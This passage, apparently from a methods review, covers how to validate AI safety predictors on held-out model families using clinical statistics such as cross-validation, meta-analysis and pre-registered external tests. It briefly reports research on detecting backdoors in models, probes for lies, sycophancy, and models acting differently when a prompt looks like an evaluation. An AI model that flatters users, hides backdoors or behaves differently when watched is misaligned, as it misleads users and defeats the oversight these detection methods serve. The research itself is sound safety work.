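Access to the new model seems to matter a lot. The channel rule failed when it used only other providers' results, and a single trial on the new model was enough to beat the fixed rule. The two main approaches in the TrojAI competition differ in a similar way. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters, and worked best on small models when the analyst had a reference set. Trigger inversion searches each new model for an input that sets off a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew, though it takes far more computation.

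A predictor can fail on a new model family even when it can query the model. MNTD queries every new classifier but fails on new architectures because it learned to interpret answers from the old ones. Text is easier to interpret across families because all language models use the same words. This may be why the hallucination probes lost little performance on other models' answers, and why LLMTrace's detectors of AI writing barely changed when a developer was missing from training, although related models remained. Activations and output probabilities have no such common format, and predictors that used them needed anchors or alignment layers to transfer.

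A rule with nothing to fit can still work on some model families and fail on others, even though it cannot have learned the quirks of particular families. Yang and colleagues tested such a rule, MM-BD, which flags a classifier if it is abnormally confident about one class. On traffic signs, its AUROC was 0.96 for ResNet18 and 0.49 for EfficientNetB0, evidently because architectures differ in how confident they normally are.

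Comparing two answers from the same model avoids part of this problem because it needs no threshold from another family. Nyoma also measured how much of a model's activation pattern lies outside its eight strongest directions. In two Qwen models and Phi-3, this measure was higher for the lie than for the honest answer to the same question in all 92 pairs. However, the comparison requires an honest answer to the same question, which a monitor would not normally have. The lie prompts were also longer, and Nyoma repeated the comparison with matched lengths only on the smaller Qwen.

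There is less evidence on how the number and variety of training families affect results. ARCGEN's results suggest that a training set helps most if it includes an architecture similar to the new one, and that adding an unhelpful architecture can make results worse. None of the language-model studies varied the number of families used for fitting, and they differ in what they predict and how they score it. They therefore don't show how much better the channel rule would have done with twenty providers, or the deception probe with ten families.

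The 79 models that Helm and colleagues collected would allow a more direct comparison. A researcher could hold out each provider together with any models derived from its weights, then vary the number of prompts sent to the new model and the number of providers in training, while keeping the outcome and method the same. This would show how many prompts make up for a missing family and whether training on more providers reduces that number.

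## Summarizing results from a few families

Holding out each model family in turn gives one score per family, and most safety studies have no more than about ten families. An average of so few scores is imprecise, and it doesn't show how much the families differ. Anyone planning to use the predictor on a new family needs to know both the average and the spread. Clinical researchers have the same problem when they develop a risk predictor on patients from several hospitals for use elsewhere.

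### Holding out one hospital at a time

*Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021) explains internal-external cross-validation, which leaves out one hospital at a time, just as a team might leave out one model family at a time. The difference is that researchers record each hospital's score with its standard error and report the variation among hospitals as a finding alongside the average.

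They record two kinds of score. Discrimination is how well the predictor ranks cases, usually measured by AUROC. Calibration is how well its predicted probabilities agree with what happens. To measure calibration, researchers fit this equation in the hospital they left out:

logit(actual risk) = α + β × logit(predicted risk)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). The calibration slope, β, is ideally 1, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Calibration-in-the-large is the value of α when β is fixed at 1. It is ideally 0, and a positive value means the predictor underestimates the risk overall.

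A random-effects meta-analysis then combines the hospitals' scores. It assumes that each hospital has its own true score, drawn from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and that the measured score also includes sampling error with variance s². (Here τ² is the variance of the predictor's performance, rather than the variance of safety across families as in the earlier derivation.) Each hospital gets a weight of 1/(s² + τ²), so large hospitals count for more, but only slightly when τ² is large. Researchers often also report I², the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences rather than sampling error.

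Van de Meent, Bel and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early-onset fetal growth restriction*. Their predictor estimates the risk that a baby who is growing too slowly in the womb will die or have serious complications. They had data on 1,453 pregnancies from six Dutch hospitals, and 38.5 percent had such an outcome.

| Measure | Ideal | Average over hospitals (95% interval) | I² |
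|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.82 (0.80 to 0.85) | 0% |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.95 (0.86 to 1.05) | 0% |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | 0.04 (−0.42 to 0.50) | 83.4% |

The predictor ranked patients about equally well in every hospital, but the level of risk it predicted was wrong in some of them. The average error in that level was close to zero (0.04), but its interval is wide. For a patient with a predicted risk of 38.5 percent, the interval corresponds to an actual risk of 29 to 51 percent in an average hospital, and the range for one new hospital would be wider.

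Most of the variation came from the hospital in Groningen, which had 147 patients. I² fell to zero when Van de Meent and colleagues used only the three largest hospitals. They suggest that Groningen's small sample may explain its result, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because I² already allows for sampling error. They also calculated that a precise test would need 1,816 patients per hospital. The largest had 416, so they treat the comparison only as an impression of consistency. The I² of zero for AUROC needs the same caution. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) advise assuming that some real variation exists even when the estimate of τ² is zero.

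### Thresholds that shift between families

Adding the same amount to every score in a family can change calibration without changing AUROC, because the ranking stays the same. However, the error rates at a fixed alarm threshold do change. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for safe answers and 2 for unsafe answers. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5 percent false alarms. The table shows what happens in a new family whose scores are all one point lower or higher.

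| Shift in scores | AUROC | False alarms | Unsafe answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point lower | 0.92 | 0.4% | 74% |
| None | 0.92 | 5% | 36% |
| One point higher | 0.92 | 26% | 9% |

If a report gave only the AUROC, the three families would look identical. A team should therefore also record the false alarm rate and the miss rate for each held-out family, using the threshold it chose on the other families.

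Shifts like this are common in medicine. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) wrote the guide to TRIPOD-Cluster, a reporting checklist for predictors developed or tested on grouped data (*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*). They write that baseline risk differs between hospitals even more often than the effects of a predictor's inputs do, and warn that differences in baseline risk make predicted risks systematically too high or too low.

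The usual fix is to re-estimate α with data from the new hospital. A safety team could do something similar by moving the threshold until a new model's false alarm rate on harmless prompts is acceptable. As with scaling, it should then make the same adjustment for each held-out family during validation, using prompts that it does not use for scoring. The results will describe the predictor together with its adjustment.

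De Jong and colleagues also consider variation among hospitals when choosing a predictor's inputs. Their algorithm adds an input only if doing so improves a combined measure that rewards good average performance and penalizes differences between the held-out groups. They tried it on 20 cohorts for predicting an irregular heartbeat and 11 studies for diagnosing blood clots, and found that good average performance and consistency across groups sometimes conflicted. A safety team could apply the same rule in the inner loop of nested cross-validation, accepting a slightly lower average for a predictor that fails less badly on its worst family.

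### What a pooled AUROC measures

Many studies put the predictions for all families together and calculate one AUROC. Suppose that 90 percent of the answers from one family are unsafe, that 10 percent of the answers from another family of equal size are unsafe, and that the predictor outputs only the family's name, coded as 1 for the riskier family and 0 for the other. AUROC compares every unsafe answer with every safe one:

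- In 81 percent of pairs (0.9 × 0.9), the unsafe answer comes from the riskier family and the safe one from the other, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 percent, both answers come from the same family. They tie, and a tie counts as half.
- In 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), the predictor ranks them the wrong way round.

The pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within each family it is 0.5, because the predictor gives every answer in a family the same score. Pooling can also make the AUROC too low, as in the earlier example where a useless predictor scored 0.30.

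The 0.90 is irrelevant to someone who monitors a single model's answers, because they all come from the same family. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* calls the relevant figure the within-cluster concordance probability and combines it across clusters by meta-analysis. Someone deciding which of several models to test in full wants to know how well the predictor ranks whole families. In this example, the only evidence for that is one comparison between two families, which random guessing would get right half the time, even though thousands of answers per family make the 0.90 look precise.

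Clinical studies often ignore such groups too. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (Wynants, Kent and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 50 randomly chosen studies that had developed cardiovascular risk predictors on data from several centres, and 39 of them ignored which centre each patient came from in their analysis. TRIPOD-Cluster now encourages researchers to test the predictor separately in each group and plot every result with its interval, along with the average, the amount of variation between groups and the range expected in new settings.

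### An interval for the next family

Suppose that a predictor has AUROCs of 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.63 on five held-out families. Their mean is 0.81 and their standard deviation s is 0.11. With k families, two different 95 percent intervals are possible:

interval for the mean = mean ± t × s / √k

interval for one new family = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

For five families, t is 2.776, from the t distribution with k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. The interval for the mean runs from 0.67 to 0.95. The interval for one new family runs from 0.48 to 1, with the upper end capped because scores above 1 are impossible. This interval includes 0.5, the score for guessing.

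The interval for the mean describes how well the predictor would do on average over many families like these, so it suits someone comparing two predictors across a whole market. Someone who has just received a model from an unfamiliar developer is better served by the interval for a new family, because good results on other families will not make up for a failure on this one. That interval is wider because it includes the differences between families, which remain however precisely the team estimates the mean.

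If the team had not tested the weakest family, the other four would have given a mean of 0.855 and an interval for a new family from 0.67 to 1. The weakest family's result, 0.63, is below that interval.

Statisticians disagree about the value of t. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (Snell, Ensor and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula with k − 2 degrees of freedom. Using it lowers the bottom of the five-family interval from 0.48 to 0.43, and the bottom of the four-family interval from 0.67 to 0.61, which is low enough to include the fifth family. Mátrai and colleagues say that k − 2 has no convincing theoretical basis, and that the standard interval misses its intended coverage when there are few studies. They also say that even a correct method reaches 95 percent coverage only on average over many meta-analyses. Any particular interval may cover much more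 or much less of the true distribution, so 0.48 is a rough figure whichever formula the team uses.

The calculation above also treats all of the spread as real. The formula that Snell and colleagues give separates out the sampling error:

interval for one new family = μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean. If each family's AUROC has a standard error of 0.05, sampling accounts for 0.0025 of the observed variance of 0.0122, which leaves a τ² of about 0.0097. With four degrees of freedom again, the lower end of the prediction interval rises only from 0.48 to 0.50, so collecting more answers from the same five families would hardly help.

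An interval that runs past 1 is a sign that AUROC is the wrong scale for this calculation. The formulas assume a normal distribution, but AUROC can't exceed 1, so families where the predictor works well cluster near 1, while those where it works poorly can fall far below. Snell and colleagues simulated predictors in 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each, large enough to make sampling error negligible. The distribution of AUROC across studies was often skewed, especially when the predictor's effects varied a lot, but much closer to normal after a logit transformation.

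On the logit scale, the five scores become 2.31, 1.99, 1.66, 1.32 and 0.53, with a mean of 1.56 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Using k − 1 degrees of freedom and converting back gives an average of 0.83, an interval for the mean of 0.67 to 0.92, and an interval for a new family of 0.37 to 0.97. The upper end is now a possible score, and the lower end is well below guessing. The logit scale isn't always better. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* suggests checking both scales with a normal probability plot, but as Snell and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell with few studies whether a departure from normality is real or due to chance. With five families, a team has to rely on the simulations and choose the scale in advance.

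### Weights and the weakest family

The mean of 0.81 gives every family equal weight. If the family with an AUROC of 0.91 supplied 1,000 of the answers and the other four supplied 100 each, weighting each family by its number of answers would raise the average to 0.87. If the weakest family supplied the 1,000 answers instead, the weighted average would be 0.69, even though the predictor's performance on each family would be the same.

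Equal weights suit a claim about an unknown family, because the number of answers collected from a known family doesn't help predict what the next one will be like. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of whether misleading context makes language models give wrong answers, weights its six models equally and never pools their counts. Row weights are right only if future cases will come from the same families in the same proportions. A team that knows the expected mix of families can weight them by that mix instead, as in the earlier calculation of miss rates.

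Some researchers prevent the imbalance when they collect the data. For example, Wynants and colleagues found a study that included only the first 10 to 20 patients from each centre. Others correct it afterwards, as Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) did in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, which measured how similar the answers of 68 models from 12 providers had become over three years. They drew one model at random from each family in each release period, fitted the trend, and repeated this 1,000 times. The answers grew more alike in every repetition, so the direction of the trend did not depend on which model represented a family. A team validating a safety predictor could do the same with the checkpoints in each family. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot correct for hidden links between families, such as distillation or shared training data.

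A study should also report the weakest family's result beside the average, since that is where users are most likely to come to harm. However, the lowest result tends to fall as a study tests more families. If AUROCs are normally distributed with a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.11, the lowest will average 0.72 among three families, 0.68 among five and 0.64 among ten.

The lowest score may also be partly bad luck, particularly in a family with few unsafe cases. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*, a methods paper for a survey of 22 countries, corrects for this by moving each result towards the mean:

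adjusted score = mean + (score − mean) × √(τ² / (τ² + s²))

If τ is 0.10 and the weakest family's AUROC has a standard error of 0.10, its adjusted score is 0.81 − 0.18 × 0.71 = 0.68. If its standard error is only 0.02, the score stays at 0.63.

AUROC can also be low because the cases are alike, which makes them harder to tell apart, as Debray and colleagues explain. A score for diagnosing blood clots in outpatients was barely better than chance when researchers used it on hospital patients. Similarly, a family whose answers are nearly all borderline will have a lower AUROC than one whose answers are either clear refusals or full instructions, even if the predictor scores both families' answers equally well.

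### What the rows are worth

Rows from the same group repeat some of each other's information. The design effect measures how much this reduces the precision of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here n is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per group, and ρ is the intraclass correlation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests that contain many variants of the same prompt. With 25 variants per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the responses carry about 29 percent as much information as the same number of independent responses.

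The paper also shows how a published result can mix up prompt-level and response-level rates. Anthropic reported in its Claude 2 model card that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. Anthropic did not report in the card how many of those were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

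*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, in 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini. All eight answered the same 350 prompts under three sets of instructions, so each prompt had about 25 responses. Keough calculated a design effect of about 5.15 for the whole audit, based on an intraclass correlation by prompt of 0.171, so the 8,830 responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. He did not adjust his published intervals for this, and they were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. The main differences between generations of Gemini remained clear when he compared them prompt by prompt.

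The effective sample size is 1,716 only for claims about new prompts. All eight models belong to the Gemini family, so the audit has only one observation for claims about new families.

For claims about families, the formula limits the effective sample size to F/ρ, where F is the number of families, however many rows are added. If ρ is 0.5, five families with 20 answers each are worth 9.5 independent answers, and five families with 1,000 answers each are worth 10. (The limit is above five because a single answer is a less precise measure of its family than an average of many.) When the aim is to estimate a predictor's average error, ρ should be calculated from the errors rather than the safety scores, because a good predictor may remove most of the resemblance within families, which would leave its errors less correlated than the scores.

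Different families can also repeat each other's information. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes

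If the correlation stayed at 0.391, adding more judges could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges reached about 94 percent.

This matters for safety predictors because panels of models often supply the labels. Jeon and colleagues used seven judges to label answers. If those judges' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the seven would be equivalent to about two independent judges. Judging harm is a different task, so the correlation could be higher or lower, but a team can measure it on a few hundred answers that people have also labelled.

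### Resampling whole families

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval without a formula. Researchers draw a new data set from their own rows with replacement, recalculate the score, repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95 percent of the results. If they draw single rows, every family appears in nearly every data set, so the interval omits most of the uncertainty about which families the study included. They should instead draw whole families, keeping all the rows in each. A more conservative version, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the hierarchical bootstrap, draws families and then draws rows with replacement within each.

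*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) analysed conversations between models, and one comparison contained only five distinct pairings. Resampling the pairings and then the conversations within them made the intervals about 1.5 times wider than resampling the conversations alone.

Researchers must also choose which groups to resample. *MisleadQA* resamples 489 groups of related questions but keeps its six models fixed, and Kohli resamples the 1,000 items but not the nine judges. Their intervals cover new questions for the same models, so a narrow interval is no evidence that the result will hold for another model.

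With only a few families, even resampling whole families gives intervals that are too narrow. For the five AUROCs above, taking every possible draw of five families with replacement gives an interval for the mean of 0.71 to 0.88, compared with 0.67 to 0.95 from the formula. About a third of the draws leave out the weakest family, and none can include a family worse than those tested. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for related methods. It warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5 percent false positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12 percent.

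Rare outcomes can also make p-values unreliable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation. For harmful compliance, the ordinary test of one effect gave a p-value of 0.025, but resampling the study's 20 items raised it to 0.18. The effect had the same direction in 99.5 percent of the resampled data sets. The p-value rose because a few resampled data sets had almost no variation in harmful compliance, which made their standard errors unstable. A team with five or ten families, of which perhaps two have many unsafe answers, should expect the same problem and show the individual results instead of relying on a single p-value.

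### Three, five or ten families

The next table keeps the logit mean and standard deviation from the five-family example and changes only the number of families. The last column does not assume a normal distribution. If the next family is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the chance that it lands between the best and worst of k earlier families is (k − 1)/(k + 1). The 22-country survey uses this rule for its intervals, after adjusting the scores as described above.

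| Families | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for a new family | Chance that a new family falls within the observed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 to 0.96 | 0.14 to 0.99 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.67 to 0.92 | 0.37 to 0.97 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.75 to 0.89 | 0.48 to 0.96 | 82% |

One clear failure among three families is enough to disprove a claim that a predictor works everywhere, but three results cannot show that it usually works, because the interval for their mean includes chance performance. The most useful report lists the three results individually, each with its interval and a description of the family. Even if all three results are good, there is a one in four chance that the result for the next family will be worse than any of them.

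Results from five families can show that a predictor beats guessing on average, but they give only a vague idea of how much its performance varies. The chance that the next family will be worse than all five is one in six. De Jong and colleagues warn that no current method can reliably estimate the variation from fewer than ten groups, so a team with five families should publish an interval for a new family only as a rough warning.

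With ten families, the average is fairly precise and an estimate of the variation becomes worth reporting. Whether the predictor is safe to use on an eleventh family depends mainly on how much the ten differ. In this example, the lower end of the interval for a new family is 0.48, and an unlimited number of families would raise it only to 0.56. If the standard deviation on the logit scale were half as large, ten families would give an interval from 0.68 to 0.92. Beyond ten families, making the predictor more consistent therefore helps more than testing it on additional families. A team would need 39 families for the range from the lowest to the highest observed result to cover a new family 95 percent of the time.

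All these figures apply to the next family only if it resembles the tested ones as much as they resemble each other. Wynants and colleagues note that hospitals that take part in research may differ from those that don't, and that success across a set of teaching hospitals cannot guarantee success in general practice. Most families in safety studies have open weights and are small enough to run cheaply, so even ten of them may be a poor guide to a large closed model.

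## Testing on model families released later

The most direct way to measure how well a predictor works on new model families is to finish developing it, wait for new families to be released, and test it on them unchanged. Medical researchers call this external validation, which means testing a finished predictor on data collected separately from the development data.

### What held-out families leave untested

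Even when a family is held out from fitting, the people who built the predictor had usually seen its data when they chose the features, the prompts and the judge that decides which answers are unsafe. Kadadekar, for example, chose the four features and the cutoff of the quantization index with data from all 45 copies available. Such choices may suit the families in the collection better than later ones, and no split of the collection can reveal this. The families also come from one period, so a predictor can do well in every fold and still fail when developers change their training methods.

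*Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) calls a predictor's performance reproducible if it holds up in a new sample from the same population, and transportable if it holds up in a related but different population. For a safety predictor, the next Qwen release mostly tests reproducibility if Alibaba has changed its methods little. The first model from a new developer, with its own architecture and safety training, tests transportability. A team could see its predictor succeed on a dozen models like the Qwen release and still know little about how well it works on models from new developers.

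In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) measure how different new data are with a "membership model", a classifier that predicts whether a patient comes from the development data or the new data. If it separates the two groups easily, validation on the new data tests transportability. A safety team could train the same kind of classifier on answers from old and new models. Language models are easy to tell apart, so the classifier might easily separate even a family similar to the old ones. The team should therefore compare how well it separates the new family with how well it separates the families held out during cross-validation.

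De Winkel and colleagues also found that a single external test can mislead. They used records of 11,931 patients with bleeding around the brain, from 14 studies, to predict how well each patient would recover. They left out one study at a time and treated each result as if it were the only external test. The AUROC averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. A safety team that tests on a single new family could likewise get an unusually high or low score, and cross-validation over ten families would better show how much performance varies. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, therefore recommend that developers build the predictor on all their data and use internal-external cross-validation to see how performance varies. They recommend external validation in later studies, preferably by independent investigators.

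### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, along with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, from three sites. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63 after testing the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the same threshold, it caught 33 percent of sepsis cases.

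Singh traced the gap to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and timed its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the model could score well by using signs that a clinician had already acted. The quantization index has a similar weakness, because its features and danger labels depend on the same keyword count of refusals. Testing the index on new families would not fix this if the test used the same keyword count.

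The Michigan team changed both the hospital and the definition of sepsis, so its result does not show how much each contributed to the gap. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Later studies show that the hospital matters too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model, with a range from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's index of general deterioration averaged 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own sites, but its end-of-life index fell from 0.89 to 0.76.

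Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for this version at four health systems, in line with or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

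### Why no validation is final

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that a good result on one external test applies only to one place and time, and they give three reasons why performance will differ elsewhere.

Researchers tested a model that predicts covid-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, and its AUROC in a new group would be expected to fall between 0.63 and 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths could range from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict more than four times the actual number of deaths in one group and about half the actual number in another.

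Measurements also differ between earlier and later model families. A neural network detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78, but this fell to 0.52 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, other traits and hospital details such as the scanner model. In AI testing, the software that runs a model, the prompt format and the judge can have the same effect as the scanner. Even switching to a better measurement can make a predictor less accurate, because the predictor learned its weights from the old one.

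Patients and measurements both change over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated the risk in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6 percent of patients would die, and 4.1 percent did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6 percent, and 2.8 percent died. Its AUROC did not systematically decline over those years.

Using a predictor can also make it less accurate. If doctors treat the patients it flags as likely to die, some of the predicted deaths will not happen. The danger is greater for safety predictors, because a developer might retrain every flagged model until the flag disappears. This retraining could change the features the predictor uses without changing how the model behaves.

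Van Calster and colleagues accept that good, consistent results from dozens of varied and recent settings would be reassuring. They recommend testing a predictor locally before relying on it in a new setting, then monitoring and updating it regularly. A published accuracy figure for a safety predictor should therefore include the dates and families of the models used to obtain it.

### Fixing the predictions in advance

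The following protocol adapts these recommendations to AI models.

1. Freeze the predictor, including its features, scaling, weights and threshold. Write down what happens when a feature is undefined, as when a model has no recognizable refusals.
2. Freeze the safety test, including the prompts, sampling settings, judge and definition of an unsafe result.
3. State which releases qualify. The rule might be every open-weight model with at least a billion parameters, released in the next six months by a developer absent from the development data. Say how the rule treats models distilled from known families.
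4. Record each prediction, or the decision to make none, in a public repository before running the safety test.
5. Run the full test on every qualifying model, including those that the predictor rates as safe.
6. Give the frozen predictor to another team, which repeats the test with its own prompts and judge.
7. Publish every result, including the failures.

Without the rule in step 3, the team will tend to test whichever models are convenient. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* reports that most external validations in medicine use data that were already available or easy to collect locally. For AI models, the equivalent would be small open models from well-known developers. A stated rule also prevents the team from dropping a family after seeing an unfavorable result.

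Step 5 matters because in normal use a team runs the full test only on flagged models, so it never discovers the unsafe ones that the predictor missed. After the trial, the team can keep looking for misses by running the full test on a random sample of the models that pass. If 200 models pass and one of 30 sampled models is unsafe, the estimate is about seven unsafe models among the 200.

In step 6, both teams' judges should score the same answers, to avoid the confusion in the Epic case. If performance drops with both judges, the new families are the likely cause. If it drops only with the second team's judge, the likely cause is that judge's labels.

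Collins and colleagues are almost certain that publication bias affects external validation, because journals show little interest in it and developers have little reason to publish poor results. With a public list of qualifying models, readers can see which results are missing.

A team that cannot wait for new releases could sort its existing families by release date, fit the predictor on the older ones and test it on the newer ones. This shows whether errors grow with time, but the team already knows how the newer families behave. Collins and colleagues also advise against splitting the data this way for the final predictor, because it leaves the most recent data out of the fit.

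### How many cases the test needs

A common rule of thumb is to test on at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider this only a starting point. They simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated predictor, each on 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90 percent, the observed risk ranged from about 60 to 100 percent across tests, so many of the tests would have wrongly suggested poor calibration. They recommend calculating the sample size from an acceptable interval width.

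Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give formulas for predictors that raise an alarm above a threshold. For sensitivity, the share of unsafe cases caught, the formula is

N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × φ)

Here φ is the share of cases that are unsafe, and SE is the standard error, which equals the desired width of the 95 percent interval divided by 3.92. They generally suggest a width of 0.1 or less. If a monitor catches 80 percent of unsafe answers, a width of 0.1 requires 246 unsafe answers, or about 2,460 answers in all if one in ten is unsafe. A false alarm rate near 5 percent needs a narrower interval, because one with a width of 0.1 would run from 0 to 10 percent. A width of 0.02 requires 1,825 safe answers, and the same 2,460 answers would include enough of them.

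These numbers apply to each new model separately and assume independent answers. Using variants of the same prompt multiplies them by the design effect. Testing a predictor that scores whole models would require 246 unsafe models, which is unrealistic. Even an interval 30 points wide would require 28 of them.

The number of families needs its own calculation. If the team defines failure in advance and then sees none in n new families, the predictor fails on less than 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of such families, with 95 percent confidence. That limit is 45 percent after five families, 26 percent after ten and 14 percent after twenty. The calculation assumes that later families come from the same population.

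### PreDE: 21 decisions on 28 candidates

*Predict Before You Deploy* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fixed its predictions in advance in this way. Its method, PreDE, predicts whether quantization will make a robot-control model fail at its tasks. It feeds the same recorded observations to the original and quantized models and calculates the average difference between their actions. The comparison needs no robot or simulator, whereas measuring task success requires many complete runs.

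For each control model, Xu and colleagues first ran the full test on a few quantized versions. The largest difference among the acceptable versions became the acceptance threshold, and the smallest among the degraded versions became the rejection threshold. PreDE accepts a new version if its difference is at or below the acceptance threshold, rejects it if the difference is at or above the rejection threshold, and makes no prediction in between. A version was acceptable if its success rate fell by at most one percentage point, and degraded if the drop was at least two points and more than twice its standard error. Any other result was unresolved.

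| Control model | Versions used to set thresholds | Acceptance threshold | Rejection threshold | New versions | Accepted | Rejected | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 6 | 0.0219 | 0.0974 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| UVA | 4 | 0.0049 | 0.0093 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

All 21 decisions matched the later results. Of the seven versions without a prediction, three were acceptable, three were unresolved, and one had lost 33 points. Abstaining therefore did not mean the damage was likely to be mild, so all seven would need a full test.

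Many of the decisions were easy, since each of the six rejected Cosmos versions failed all 100 of its runs. Xu and colleagues afterwards checked a rule that accepted any version with at least four bits per weight, and it also never accepted a degraded version. It accepted 11 of the 16 acceptable versions, while PreDE accepted 13. The "acceptable" labels are imprecise because 100 runs cannot reliably detect a loss of one or two points.

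More importantly, these were new versions of known models. The two control models' thresholds differ so much that UVA's threshold would have rejected a Cosmos version that had a difference of 0.0194 but succeeded in 98 of 100 runs. A third model, Fast-WAM, lost 5.4 points at a smaller difference than one where Cosmos lost only 0.5. Differences in tasks and in how each model represents actions may explain some of this, but PreDE would still need full tests of several versions from a new family before it could make any prediction for that family.

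### When a new model is too unfamiliar

PreDE makes no prediction when a version's score falls between two thresholds. It has no check for whether the model itself is of an unfamiliar kind. Ecologists have a method for this, which they call the area of applicability. It is the part of a map where the errors from cross-validation can be expected to hold, because the conditions there resemble those at the measured sites. Meyer and colleagues include it in the same software as distance-matched folds. Adapted to AI models, it works like this:

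1. Put all the predictor's features on the same scale, then multiply each by its importance in the fitted predictor.
2. For every model in the development data, find the distance to the nearest model from another family.
3. Use the largest of these distances as the cutoff, perhaps after removing outliers.
4. Find the distance from the new model to the nearest development model. If it exceeds the cutoff, make no prediction and run the full test.

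Suppose a predictor uses two features with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and the distance cutoff is 1.1. One new model differs from its nearest neighbour by 0.8 on the first feature and 1.2 on the second. The weighted differences are 1.2 and 0.6, so the distance is √(1.44 + 0.36) = 1.34, which is above the cutoff. Another new model differs by 0.4 and 1.6, so its distance is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0, and the predictor can be used. Without the weights, the second model would be farther from its nearest neighbour than the first.

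The cutoff has to come from the same split as the error estimate. If the team had validated on random splits, most test models would have had a similar model from the same family in the training set, and the cutoff would have been very small. Almost every new family would then exceed it, which is appropriate because random splits provide no evidence about such families.

Meyer and colleagues add two refinements. First, they count how many training points lie within the cutoff, since a single neighbour is weaker support than many. For AI models it would be better to count families, because a dozen copies of one checkpoint add little support. Second, they fit a curve of cross-validation error against distance, which gives each new case its own expected error instead of a yes or no.

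A distance cutoff can fail when a model looks familiar but behaves differently, like the "uncensored" model that received a high separation score from Messenger's scanner. Distances may also be poor at separating familiar models from unfamiliar ones, as Hu and colleagues found with their fingerprints. A team should therefore check that errors grow with distance on held-out families before relying on a cutoff.

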